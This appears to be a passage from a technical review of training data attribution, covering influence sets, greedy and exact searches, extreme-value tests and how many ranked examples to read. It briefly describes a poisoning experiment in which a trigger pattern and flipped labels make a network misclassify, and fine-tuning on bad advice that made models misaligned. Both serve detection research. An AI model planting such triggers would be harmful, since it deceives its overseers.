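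Summed scores seem to agree less closely with retraining results for neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, built groups of similar examples and tested six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks. The correlation between summed scores and retraining results ranged from strong to almost zero.

Finding the most influential set is harder than comparing given groups because there are so many candidates. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points out of 100, and Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking them all would take 200 days at a millionth of a second each. Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a shortcut in 2020, which Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. The shortcut scores a set by adding up the first-order scores of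 its points, so the set with the highest total is the $k$ points with the highest scores, which can be found by sorting.

This was enough to cast doubt on published results. In a trial of small loans involving more than 16,500 households, dropping 15 of them reversed the estimated effect on profits, and the reversed effect was statistically significant. Anyone can check this by deleting those households and rerunning the analysis. But a small set that reverses a result may exist even when sorting by score doesn't find one.

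Hu and colleagues explain how this happens. Sorting by first-order scores can miss even the single most influential point, because these scores leave out leverage. Using exact individual effects fixes that problem but still doesn't account for joint influence. Even when two points have effects in the same direction, those effects can partly cancel, so that removing both points has less effect than removing just one. This can't happen with a single coefficient, as in the example above. A high correlation across all points or groups gives little protection, since the search picks out the extreme cases, where the errors are largest.

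They also question the linear datamodeling score, because a method could do well on it by fitting the score's additive assumption rather than by measuring influence better.

### Removing one point at a time

A natural improvement is greedy removal. The researcher deletes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every score, and repeats until $k$ points are gone. This deals with masking in the six-point example because, once the first copy is gone, removing the second changes the slope by 0.391, which easily makes it the next choice.

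Hu and colleagues compared greedy removal with a single sort on a regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression, and a small network for handwritten digits. In all three, greedy removal found sets that were more influential on average, whatever the size of the set. For the network, greedy removal required retraining several models after each removal, or approximating this, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

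Greedy removal can still fail, because it never reverses an earlier choice. In the seven-point example, it removes (3, 0.8) first and then one copy, for a total change of 0.077. Removing the two copies instead would give a change of 0.121. Hu and colleagues prove that this failure occurs in a family of regressions with clusters of identical points.

Huang and colleagues are more positive about greedy removal, the only method that passed all their tests on simulated and real regressions. Methods that added up individual effects failed when a few points lay far from the rest. But Huang and colleagues were asking whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient, and a greedy search can answer that correctly with a set that isn't the most influential one. Someone who wants to read the responsible examples needs the right examples as much as a large enough effect.

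### An exact search

For one coefficient of a linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast search that always returns the most influential set. It works because the effect of removing a set $S$ is a ratio of two sums. To find the set whose removal raises the slope most, write $w_i = -x_i r_i$ for the downward push of point $i$ and $c_i = x_i^2$ for the curvature it supplies. The change in the slope is then

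$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} c_i}.$$

A point can belong in the set because it pushes the slope down or because removing it makes the slope of the remaining data easier to change. The search scores each point as $w_i + \eta c_i$, picks the $k$ highest, and sets $\eta$ to the change in slope from removing them. It rescores the points with the new $\eta$ and repeats these steps until the set stops changing.

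In the seven-point example with $k=2$, the search starts at $\eta=0$:

| Point | Push | Curvature | Score at $\eta=0$ | Score at $\eta=0.077$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.8) | 2.39 | 9 | 2.39 | 3.08 |
| Each copy of (6, 3.0) | 1.15 | 36 | 1.15 | 3.91 |

The other four points have negative scores. The first round picks (3, 0.8) and one copy, which gives $\eta = 0.077$. The second round picks both copies, which gives 0.121. Scoring the points again returns the same pair, so the search ends.

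Konrad and Kuschnig tested the search in simulations small enough to check every set. It found the best set in every one of more than 10,000 trials per design. With a million data points, it picked the most influential 100,000 in under 0.2 seconds.

They applied it to seven trials of small loans. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy removal often came close to the largest possible change but chose different observations. In the Mongolian trial, it fell short in one direction from one set size onward, and the shortfall grew as more observations were removed. In all the trials, the best set of one size was often not contained in the best set of the next size.

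The search works only if the effect of removing examples has this ratio form. A regression with other variables has this form if the researcher first subtracts what those variables predict, but the influence of training examples on a neural network's output does not.

### Choosing examples that differ

For neural networks, researchers have instead tried to stop the chosen examples from repeating one another. Heo and colleagues do this with a more accurate approximation of the query's loss $f$. If $\Delta_S$ is the estimated shift in the parameters when group $S$ is added or removed, then

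$$\text{change in } f \approx \nabla f^{\top}\Delta_S + \tfrac12\,\Delta_S^{\top}H_f\,\Delta_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the curvature of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples. When someone adds examples to lower the loss, two examples that shift the model in similar ways make this term larger, which reduces their combined benefit. In logistic regression, similar examples with the same label overlap in this way, while similar examples with different labels complement each other.

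They used the formula to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, which rate each example separately. On school mathematics, the model scored 19 when trained on those highest-scoring examples and 47 when trained on random ones.

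However, the formula doesn't solve masking. It still adds up the parameter shifts of individual examples, which interact only through the curvature of the query's loss. In the duplicated-point regression, the query is the slope itself, which has no curvature, so the prediction for removing both copies would stay at 0.054.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) chooses training examples by how much they reduce uncertainty about the model's output on the query. The fastest version of the method represents each example and the query as vectors derived from gradients. It first picks the example whose vector has the largest squared dot product with the query's vector. It then subtracts from the query's vector the part that the chosen example accounts for, and searches again with what is left.

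Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6) and the training set has two copies of (1, 0) and one example at (0, 1). An ordinary ranking puts the two copies first, with squared products of 0.64 against 0.36. With a noise setting of 1, the method shrinks the query to (0.4, 0.6) after choosing one copy. The second copy now scores only 0.16, so the example at (0, 1) comes next. With a noise setting of 10, the query would shrink only to (0.73, 0.6), and the second copy would still come second. How varied the list is depends on this setting.

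In one test, Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and changed their labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. 50 training images were responsible for each error. A slower version of the method found all 50 in its top 50, while influence functions found about 6% of them. But ranking by similarity of the network's internal features found 98.5% without selecting for variety, so variety doesn't explain the method's success.

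A more relevant test compared small training sets. A network reached 35.3% accuracy when trained on 500 images chosen by a variant of the fast method that skips one approximation. It reached 30.8% with random images and 23.2% with the images that had the highest average influence. Much of the gap arose because the influence rankings neglected some classes, but they remained behind even with equal numbers of images from each class. The advantage was less consistent when the aim was to change a prediction by removing examples. On a language task, influence functions did best when fewer examples were removed.

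Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, instead train a model to predict the measured effects of whole groups. Their model predicted the results of retraining better than gradient methods that add up scores. However, it weights each example by its similarity to the query and never compares the examples with one another, so two copies still get the same weight.

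A varied list shows a reader more of the kinds of text that matter, but it hides how common each kind is. Reporting how many similar examples each entry stands for would help.

### Is the largest influence larger than chance would produce?

Every dataset has a most influential set, so finding one isn't a sign that anything is wrong. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig provide a test for whether its influence is excessive. It starts from an exact formula for the effect of any set on a linear regression:

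$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \bigl(X_{-S}^{\top}X_{-S}\bigr)^{-1}X_S^{\top}r_S.$$

$X_S$ holds the inputs of the points in the set, $r_S$ their residuals in the full fit, and $X_{-S}$ the inputs of all the other points. For the two copies of (6, 3.0), the sum of inputs times residuals is 2 × 6 × (−0.366) = −4.39, and the remaining curvature is 10. The copies therefore lower the slope by 0.439, as before, and this calculation doesn't require refitting the line.

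In a large dataset, removing a few points hardly changes the curvature, so extreme influence comes from extreme values of the product of input and residual. As before, the product's tail is as heavy as the heavier of the two tails. The highest influence scores therefore depend on how the largest of many such products behaves.

Suppose there are $n$ independent values, each exceeding $x$ with probability $x^{-a}$. The chance that all of them stay below $n^{1/a}z$ is

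$$\left(1-\frac{z^{-a}}{n}\right)^{n} \to\; e^{-z^{-a}},$$

which is the Fréchet distribution. If each value instead exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, the chance that all of them stay below $\log n + z$ is

$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-z}}{n}\right)^{n} \to\; e^{-e^{-z}},$$

which is the Gumbel distribution. The difference is large. When the number of values grows from a thousand to a million, the typical maximum rises tenfold for a power law with index 3, but only from about 7 to about 14 for the exponential. The Fréchet distribution also has a power-law tail of its own, so a maximum several times the typical size isn't that unusual.

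For sets of a fixed size, the maximum influence follows a Fréchet distribution when the tails are heavy, because the largest product dominates the sum, and a Gumbel distribution when the tails are light. Konrad and Kuschnig also derive a Gumbel distribution for sets that grow with the data but make up a shrinking share of it. This holds for heavy or light tails as long as the products have finite variance, they argue, because a sum of many products approaches a bell curve. That step is less secure in their outline, because the bell curve result describes sums of random draws, and the most influential set is selected to contain the largest products. Their simulations support the fixed-size results, often with as few as 50 or 100 data points.

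To run the test, the researcher first estimates how heavy the tails of the inputs and residuals are and picks the Fréchet or Gumbel distribution accordingly. The researcher then sets the suspicious points aside, splits the other data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and fits the distribution to these maxima. A block is smaller than the full dataset, so its maximum tends to be lower than the full dataset's. With $M$ blocks and a Gumbel distribution of scale $b$, adding $b\log M$ to the location corrects for this. Finally, the researcher calculates how often the fitted distribution would produce an influence at least as large as the observed one.

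One application is to a study that found rugged terrain to be good for African economies but bad for others. Earlier work had shown that the result was no longer statistically significant without the Seychelles and one other small country, such as Rwanda or the Comoros. The Seychelles alone shifted the estimate by 0.077. The fitted Gumbel distribution had a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, so a shift this large should occur by chance in about one in a million datasets. Konrad and Kuschnig print a probability below $10^{-16}$, which doesn't match these parameters, but the conclusion is the same. They conclude that the Seychelles' influence is excessive and that country size may be distorting the result.

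A large shift can still pass the test. In a dataset on the incomes of 32,561 people, removing the most influential 1% could raise the estimated effect of being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021. Both changes were within the range expected from random sampling.

The test applies only to linear regression, with or without a penalty on large coefficients, and it assumes that inputs and residuals are independent. Extending it to logistic regression or neural networks would need new theory, because the exact formula for removing a set does not hold for them.

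## How many examples to read

How many examples to read depends on the purpose. Ten or fifty may be enough to form a hypothesis about one output, but accounting for most of the influence on that output can take hundreds of thousands. Cleaning up wrong labels requires finding as many of them as possible. Someone choosing data to remove may need to rank the whole dataset but read very little of it.

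### Cut-offs in use

Published cut-offs range from ten examples to a fifth of the dataset, and the reasons for them are mostly practical. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, selected the 128 most helpful passages for each query to test the effect of one more training step, because their model was trained on 128 passages per step.

| Cut-off | Used by | Purpose |
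|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | Sindlinger and colleagues, Chang and colleagues | Checking whether the texts contain a pattern or support a fact |
| Top 100 and top 500 | Ruis and colleagues | Searching for answers to the queries |
| Top 128 | Li, Le and colleagues | Taking one more training step |
| Top 1% | Wojnowicz and colleagues | Shortening a list of suspect files |
| Top 2.5% | Luo and colleagues | Deleting, doubling or rewriting examples |
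| Top 1%, 5% and 20% | Paulo and colleagues | Retraining with or without the examples |

Ruis and colleagues don't explain in their main text why they stopped at 500. That is 0.01% of their documents, and Grosse and colleagues fitted their power laws to the same fraction. Paulo and colleagues don't justify 20% either, but they tested several other sizes, so the choice matters less.

If the scores follow a power law, there is no natural place to stop reading. Going ten times as far down the ranking divides the score by $10^{1/a}$, whatever the starting rank. At the average slope that Ruis and colleagues found for reasoning queries, the 100th document scores 44% as high as the 10th. Even with a tail index $a$ of 1.1, it would score 12% as high.

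### How many examples to score

Researchers also have to decide how many examples to score. Grosse and colleagues first used a keyword search to pick 10,000 sequences for each query and scored only those. This saves compute, but it misses influential text that shares few words with the query.

They then estimated that, for most queries, they would need to score about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten at least as influential as the keyword search's top ten. They scanned at least 10 million in their remaining experiments.

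The estimate came from the fitted power laws. If $x_{500}$ is the 500th highest score among 5 million sequences, a random sequence exceeds a higher score $x$ with probability $10^{-4}(x/x_{500})^{-a}$. Finding ten such sequences therefore takes a scan of about

$$N = 100{,}000\,\left(\frac{x}{x_{500}}\right)^{a}.$$

Finding ten sequences that are twice as influential requires scanning $2^a$ times as many sequences, where $a$ is the tail index. The shutdown query has a tail index of 1.28, so the scan must be 2.4 times as large. For an index of 3, it must be eight times as large.

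Matching a keyword search is an easy standard to meet. A random scan of 1% of a corpus has a 90% chance of missing all ten of the corpus's most influential sequences, no matter how carefully someone reads the results. But one scan can handle many queries. Ruis and colleagues could process about 80 at once, so adding a few unrelated queries for comparison takes little extra compute.

### Finding wrong labels

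*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats the reading budget as a fraction $b$ of the data and measures what share of the wrong labels remains after inspection. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a perfect ranking leaves $1-b/\eta$ of the wrong labels, and a random ranking leaves $1-b$. The paper compares methods at $b=\eta$, the smallest budget at which a perfect ranking finds every wrong label.

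Real rankings vary widely. In each of these experiments, about 10% of the labels were wrong:

| Data | Share inspected | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 9s (Jørgensen and colleagues) | 9% | almost 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (Pruthi and colleagues) | 20% | more than 80% |
| ImageNet, transformer network (Li, Le and colleagues) | 10% | about 44% |
| ImageNet, convolutional network (Li, Le and colleagues) | 10% | about 24% |

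The ImageNet figures are rough conversions of results from Li, Le and colleagues, who report how often a wrongly labelled image outranks a correctly labelled one. This happened 84% of the time for their best method on the transformer and 68% on the convolutional network. The conversion assumes that the scores of wrongly and correctly labelled images follow bell curves of equal width.

All four results come from labels that researchers changed on purpose. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested methods that detect errors by comparing a model's predictions with the labels. All of them performed poorly on real errors, although earlier results on artificial errors had been more promising. Budgets based on artificial errors are therefore probably too small. Jørgensen and colleagues could also choose a good cut-off for the digits because they knew which labels they had changed.

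Sometimes reading only part of the dataset isn't enough. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits 400,000 labelled documents. Labelling errors are common and follow consistent patterns because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learns the errors and predicts them confidently, so automatic methods that rely on its predictions miss them. An influence ranking would probably have the same problem, because a wrong label that agrees with thousands of others doesn't stand out.

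For the malware detector, Wojnowicz and colleagues argue that reading beyond the 133 suspect files in the top 1% would bring diminishing returns. The other 1,647 suspect files do have less influence on the model, but they may be mislabeled just as often, because the analysts didn't examine them. A security company would probably want to find the malware among those too.

### Explaining one output

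Ten examples can suggest a hypothesis, but they give a poor estimate of how common a kind of text is near the top. If six of the top ten texts are science fiction, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If 30 of the top 50 are, the range narrows to 45–74%.

The top ten examples can also all reflect one cause when there are several. Li, Le and colleagues trained an image generator on 600 pictures covering ten Pokémon characters, ten artistic styles and ten backgrounds, with 20 pictures of each. They then generated pictures that each combined a character, a style and a background, so each had 60 relevant training pictures.

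With an ordinary gradient method, 96% of the top-ten pictures matched at least one of the three elements, but the matches were uneven: 65% matched the style, 22% the character and only 9% the background. A reader who looked at all ten would see, on average, less than one with the right background. Giving more weight to the parts of the network that respond to characters raised the share of character matches to 52%. Separate queries for separate features of an output may therefore help more than a longer list.

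A longer list also includes more irrelevant examples, sooner in some datasets than in others. Li, Le and colleagues propose a method that learns which parameters to trust by treating the top $k$ examples as truly influential. On a dataset of 5,000 paintings, it worked about equally well for values of $k$ up to 100. On a dataset of 600 Pokémon pictures, it did worse than the original rankings at $k=50$, which is 8% of the dataset. The researchers attribute this to uninfluential pictures among the 50.

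### Accounting for most of the influence

Rearranging the earlier formula for the top share gives the fraction of examples needed to cover a share $C$ of the positive influence:

$$p = C^{\,1/(1-1/a)}.$$

The table applies this to half of the positive influence, using the tail indices of Grosse and colleagues' three heaviest-tailed queries. (These are one less than the exponents in their paper.)

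| Tail index | Examples needed for half | Out of 5 million | Out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05% | 2,400 | 3 |
| 1.28 | 4.2% | 210,000 | 250 |
| 1.57 | 15% | 740,000 | 890 |

The totals count only examples with positive scores. The figures are illustrative because the formula assumes that the power law holds for all positive scores, but Grosse and colleagues fitted it only to the top 0.01% of scores.

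The formula also underestimates how many examples are needed at the lowest index, even for perfect power-law data. With an index of 1.1, 37% of the theoretical total comes from scores so extreme that fewer than one in ten sets of 6,000 examples would contain one. In a typical set of that size, covering half takes roughly 100 examples, while the formula gives 3. In a typical set of 5 million, it takes about 20,000, while the formula gives 2,400.

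The number of sequences to read can also be estimated from measured shares of influence, without a fitted curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held 52% of the positive influence for the most concentrated query, so covering half would take up to 50,000 sequences in a scan of 5 million. For the least concentrated query, the top 1% held only 12%. Each lower-ranked sequence adds no more than those above it, so covering half would take at least 4.2% of the scan, or about 208,000 sequences. These numbers could be smaller if much of the weak influence cancels out, as Grosse and colleagues suspect.

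Reading 50,000 sequences at a minute and a half each would take 1,250 hours, so one person can't read the sequences that account for most of the influence on a large model's output. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 short examples is small enough for someone to read in full in a few weeks.

A researcher can estimate what kinds of text make up the total positive influence by reading a random sample of sequences, with each one's chance of selection proportional to its positive score. If 30 of 100 sampled sequences are fiction, fiction accounts for about 30% of the positive influence, give or take 9 percentage points. This standard survey technique works whatever the shape of the tail, but any errors in the scores carry over to the estimate.

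### Choosing data to remove

Retraining is a better guide than reading to how much data to remove. Paulo and colleagues found that the best size depended on the test. A model trained for one pass on 1% of the bad career advice hardly became misaligned, whichever examples they chose. But that 1% was only 59 examples, which fill four training batches, so there was little chance to see a difference between selections. With 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on the selection.

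Removing more examples also makes it easier to see whether a ranking works. Liu and colleagues found that their scores for attribution methods rose steadily with the number of images removed, because the retrained models changed more.

Reading examples still helps show what a removal would throw away, and a random sample of the removal list is enough. If a reader finds nothing worth keeping in 60 sampled examples, it's unlikely that more than about 5% of the list is worth keeping.

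### When to stop reading

People who search large document collections, for example for a lawsuit, also have to decide when they have read enough. A computer ranks the documents for them by likely relevance. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes several simple stopping rules, such as reading a fixed number of documents, reading a fixed share of the collection, or stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row.

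A run of 50 irrelevant documents is good evidence only that the rate of relevant documents has fallen below about 6%. If 1% of the documents at that depth are relevant, the chance of such a run is 61%. If the rate stays at 1% for the next 50,000 documents, a reader who stops after the run will miss 500 relevant ones.

The target rule guarantees a low chance of stopping too early. Reviewers first read documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, then read down the ranked list until they have reached all ten. They can stop before finding 70% of the relevant documents only if all ten are within the first 70%, which has a probability of at most $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that nine documents are enough for 95% confidence, since $0.7^9$ is 4%. It also warns that one wrong judgement can add a lot of reading, because a document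 mistakenly included in the ten may rank near the bottom, and the reviewers will keep reading until they reach it.

This rule could work well for finding wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a reader needs to check about 100 random examples to find ten. But the rule is impractical for tracing a fact through pretraining data. If one passage in 10,000 mentions the fact, a reader needs to read about 100,000 random passages to find ten that do.

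Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, instead estimate how many relevant documents remain. They found that their rules met a range of targets accurately while substantially reducing review costs. But all these rules aim to find documents that a reader would recognise as relevant, and an influential example may not look relevant. A rule can therefore guarantee that someone has seen 70% of the texts about a subject without guaranteeing that those texts account for 70% of the influence.

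### Reading by language models

Language models make it practical to inspect many more examples. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 100 documents for each question using keywords from the answer, and checked the matches by hand. They also used Command R+, a language model with about 100 billion parameters, to search the top 500, and checked the answers it found. It found every answer the manual search had found, and more. With 80 questions, it processed 40,000 question-document pairs for each of the two models in the study. Command R+ dates from 2024, so current models should do at least as well.

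*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automated reading without any influence ranking. The 1,800 transcripts showed AI agents negotiating with one another during training. Each was about 50,000 tokens long, for a total of about 90 million tokens, as much text as 176,000 of Grosse and colleagues' sequences. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every transcript, a second round of summaries condensed each batch of 36, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the 50 batch summaries to suggest how the agents' behaviour had changed.

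Under 1% of that text reached the last step, so the final model could not detect a detail that the summaries had left out. Asking a model the same question about every example is more direct, but if it wrongly flags 1% of 50,000 sequences, a person has to sort through 500 false hits.

If a model can read the whole scan, the ranking is no longer needed to choose what to read, but it is still useful for comparing texts at different ranks. Ruis and colleagues counted the sources of their documents at several cut-offs. For reasoning questions, they found that code sources other than StackExchange were about twice as common as expected, from the top 50 down to the top 50,000, which ten documents would be too few to show.

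### A reading procedure

None of the works discussed here tests a complete procedure for reading an influence ranking. Experiments support some of the steps below, and the rest are based on judgement.

1. Calculate the scores for at least two training runs with different seeds, and give priority to examples that rank high with the same sign in both. K and Søgaard's comparison of training runs is good evidence for this step. *f-INE* (2025) builds the randomness of training into its definition of influence. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, it found about as many of them as TracIn and somewhat more than influence functions. The number found also rose more smoothly as the list got longer, which makes it easier to judge what further reading would bring.

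2. Plot score against rank on logarithmic axes, separately for helpful and harmful examples. If a few examples stand clear of the rest, read all of them. If the plot is a straight line, it offers no natural cut-off. This step is mostly judgement. Li, Le and colleagues suspect that the harmful end is mainly noise, because learning from the bottom of the ranking helped their method less than learning from the top. But it still improved four of the five attribution methods they tried it on, and in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, removing the bottom fifth had a larger effect than removing the top fifth. The harmful end is therefore worth reading too.

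3. Group duplicates and closely related texts, then read one or two from each group and record the group's size. There is good evidence that duplicates can hide one another's influence, but how broadly to define a group is a judgement. An automatic method that favours variety can help, although the one by Tailor and colleagues gives credit to examples that make the model more certain, not to wrong labels, so it suits explanation better than data cleaning.

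4. Add examples from the middle of the ranking and a random sample, shuffle everything, and hide the ranks. Reading the middle has some support, because Paulo and colleagues found that effects changed gradually across the whole ranking. Hiding the ranks is ordinary good practice, and the closest precedent only goes part of the way. Grosse and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of queries and influential sequences without explaining where the sequences came from, and the workers found most of them relevant. But they saw only top-ranked sequences, so nobody knows how many random ones they would also have called relevant.

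5. Read in blocks of about 50 from each end, and stop when relevant examples are no more common than in the random sample. Someone other than the reader, or a short program, can keep track of the ranks and decide when to stop. This rule is borrowed from document review and untested on influence rankings. It is also imprecise, because telling a rate of 10% from one of 5% reliably takes about 430 examples from each source. In practice, the reader will stop when the difference becomes too small to notice.

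6. Retrain without the groups that seem to matter, and compare the result with removing the same number of random examples, using several seeds for each. This is the best-supported step. Ruis and colleagues did it with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and removing the documents with the most influence lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing random ones. For a model that is too expensive to retrain, a smaller model or a fine-tuning run can stand in, but different models can depend on different examples.
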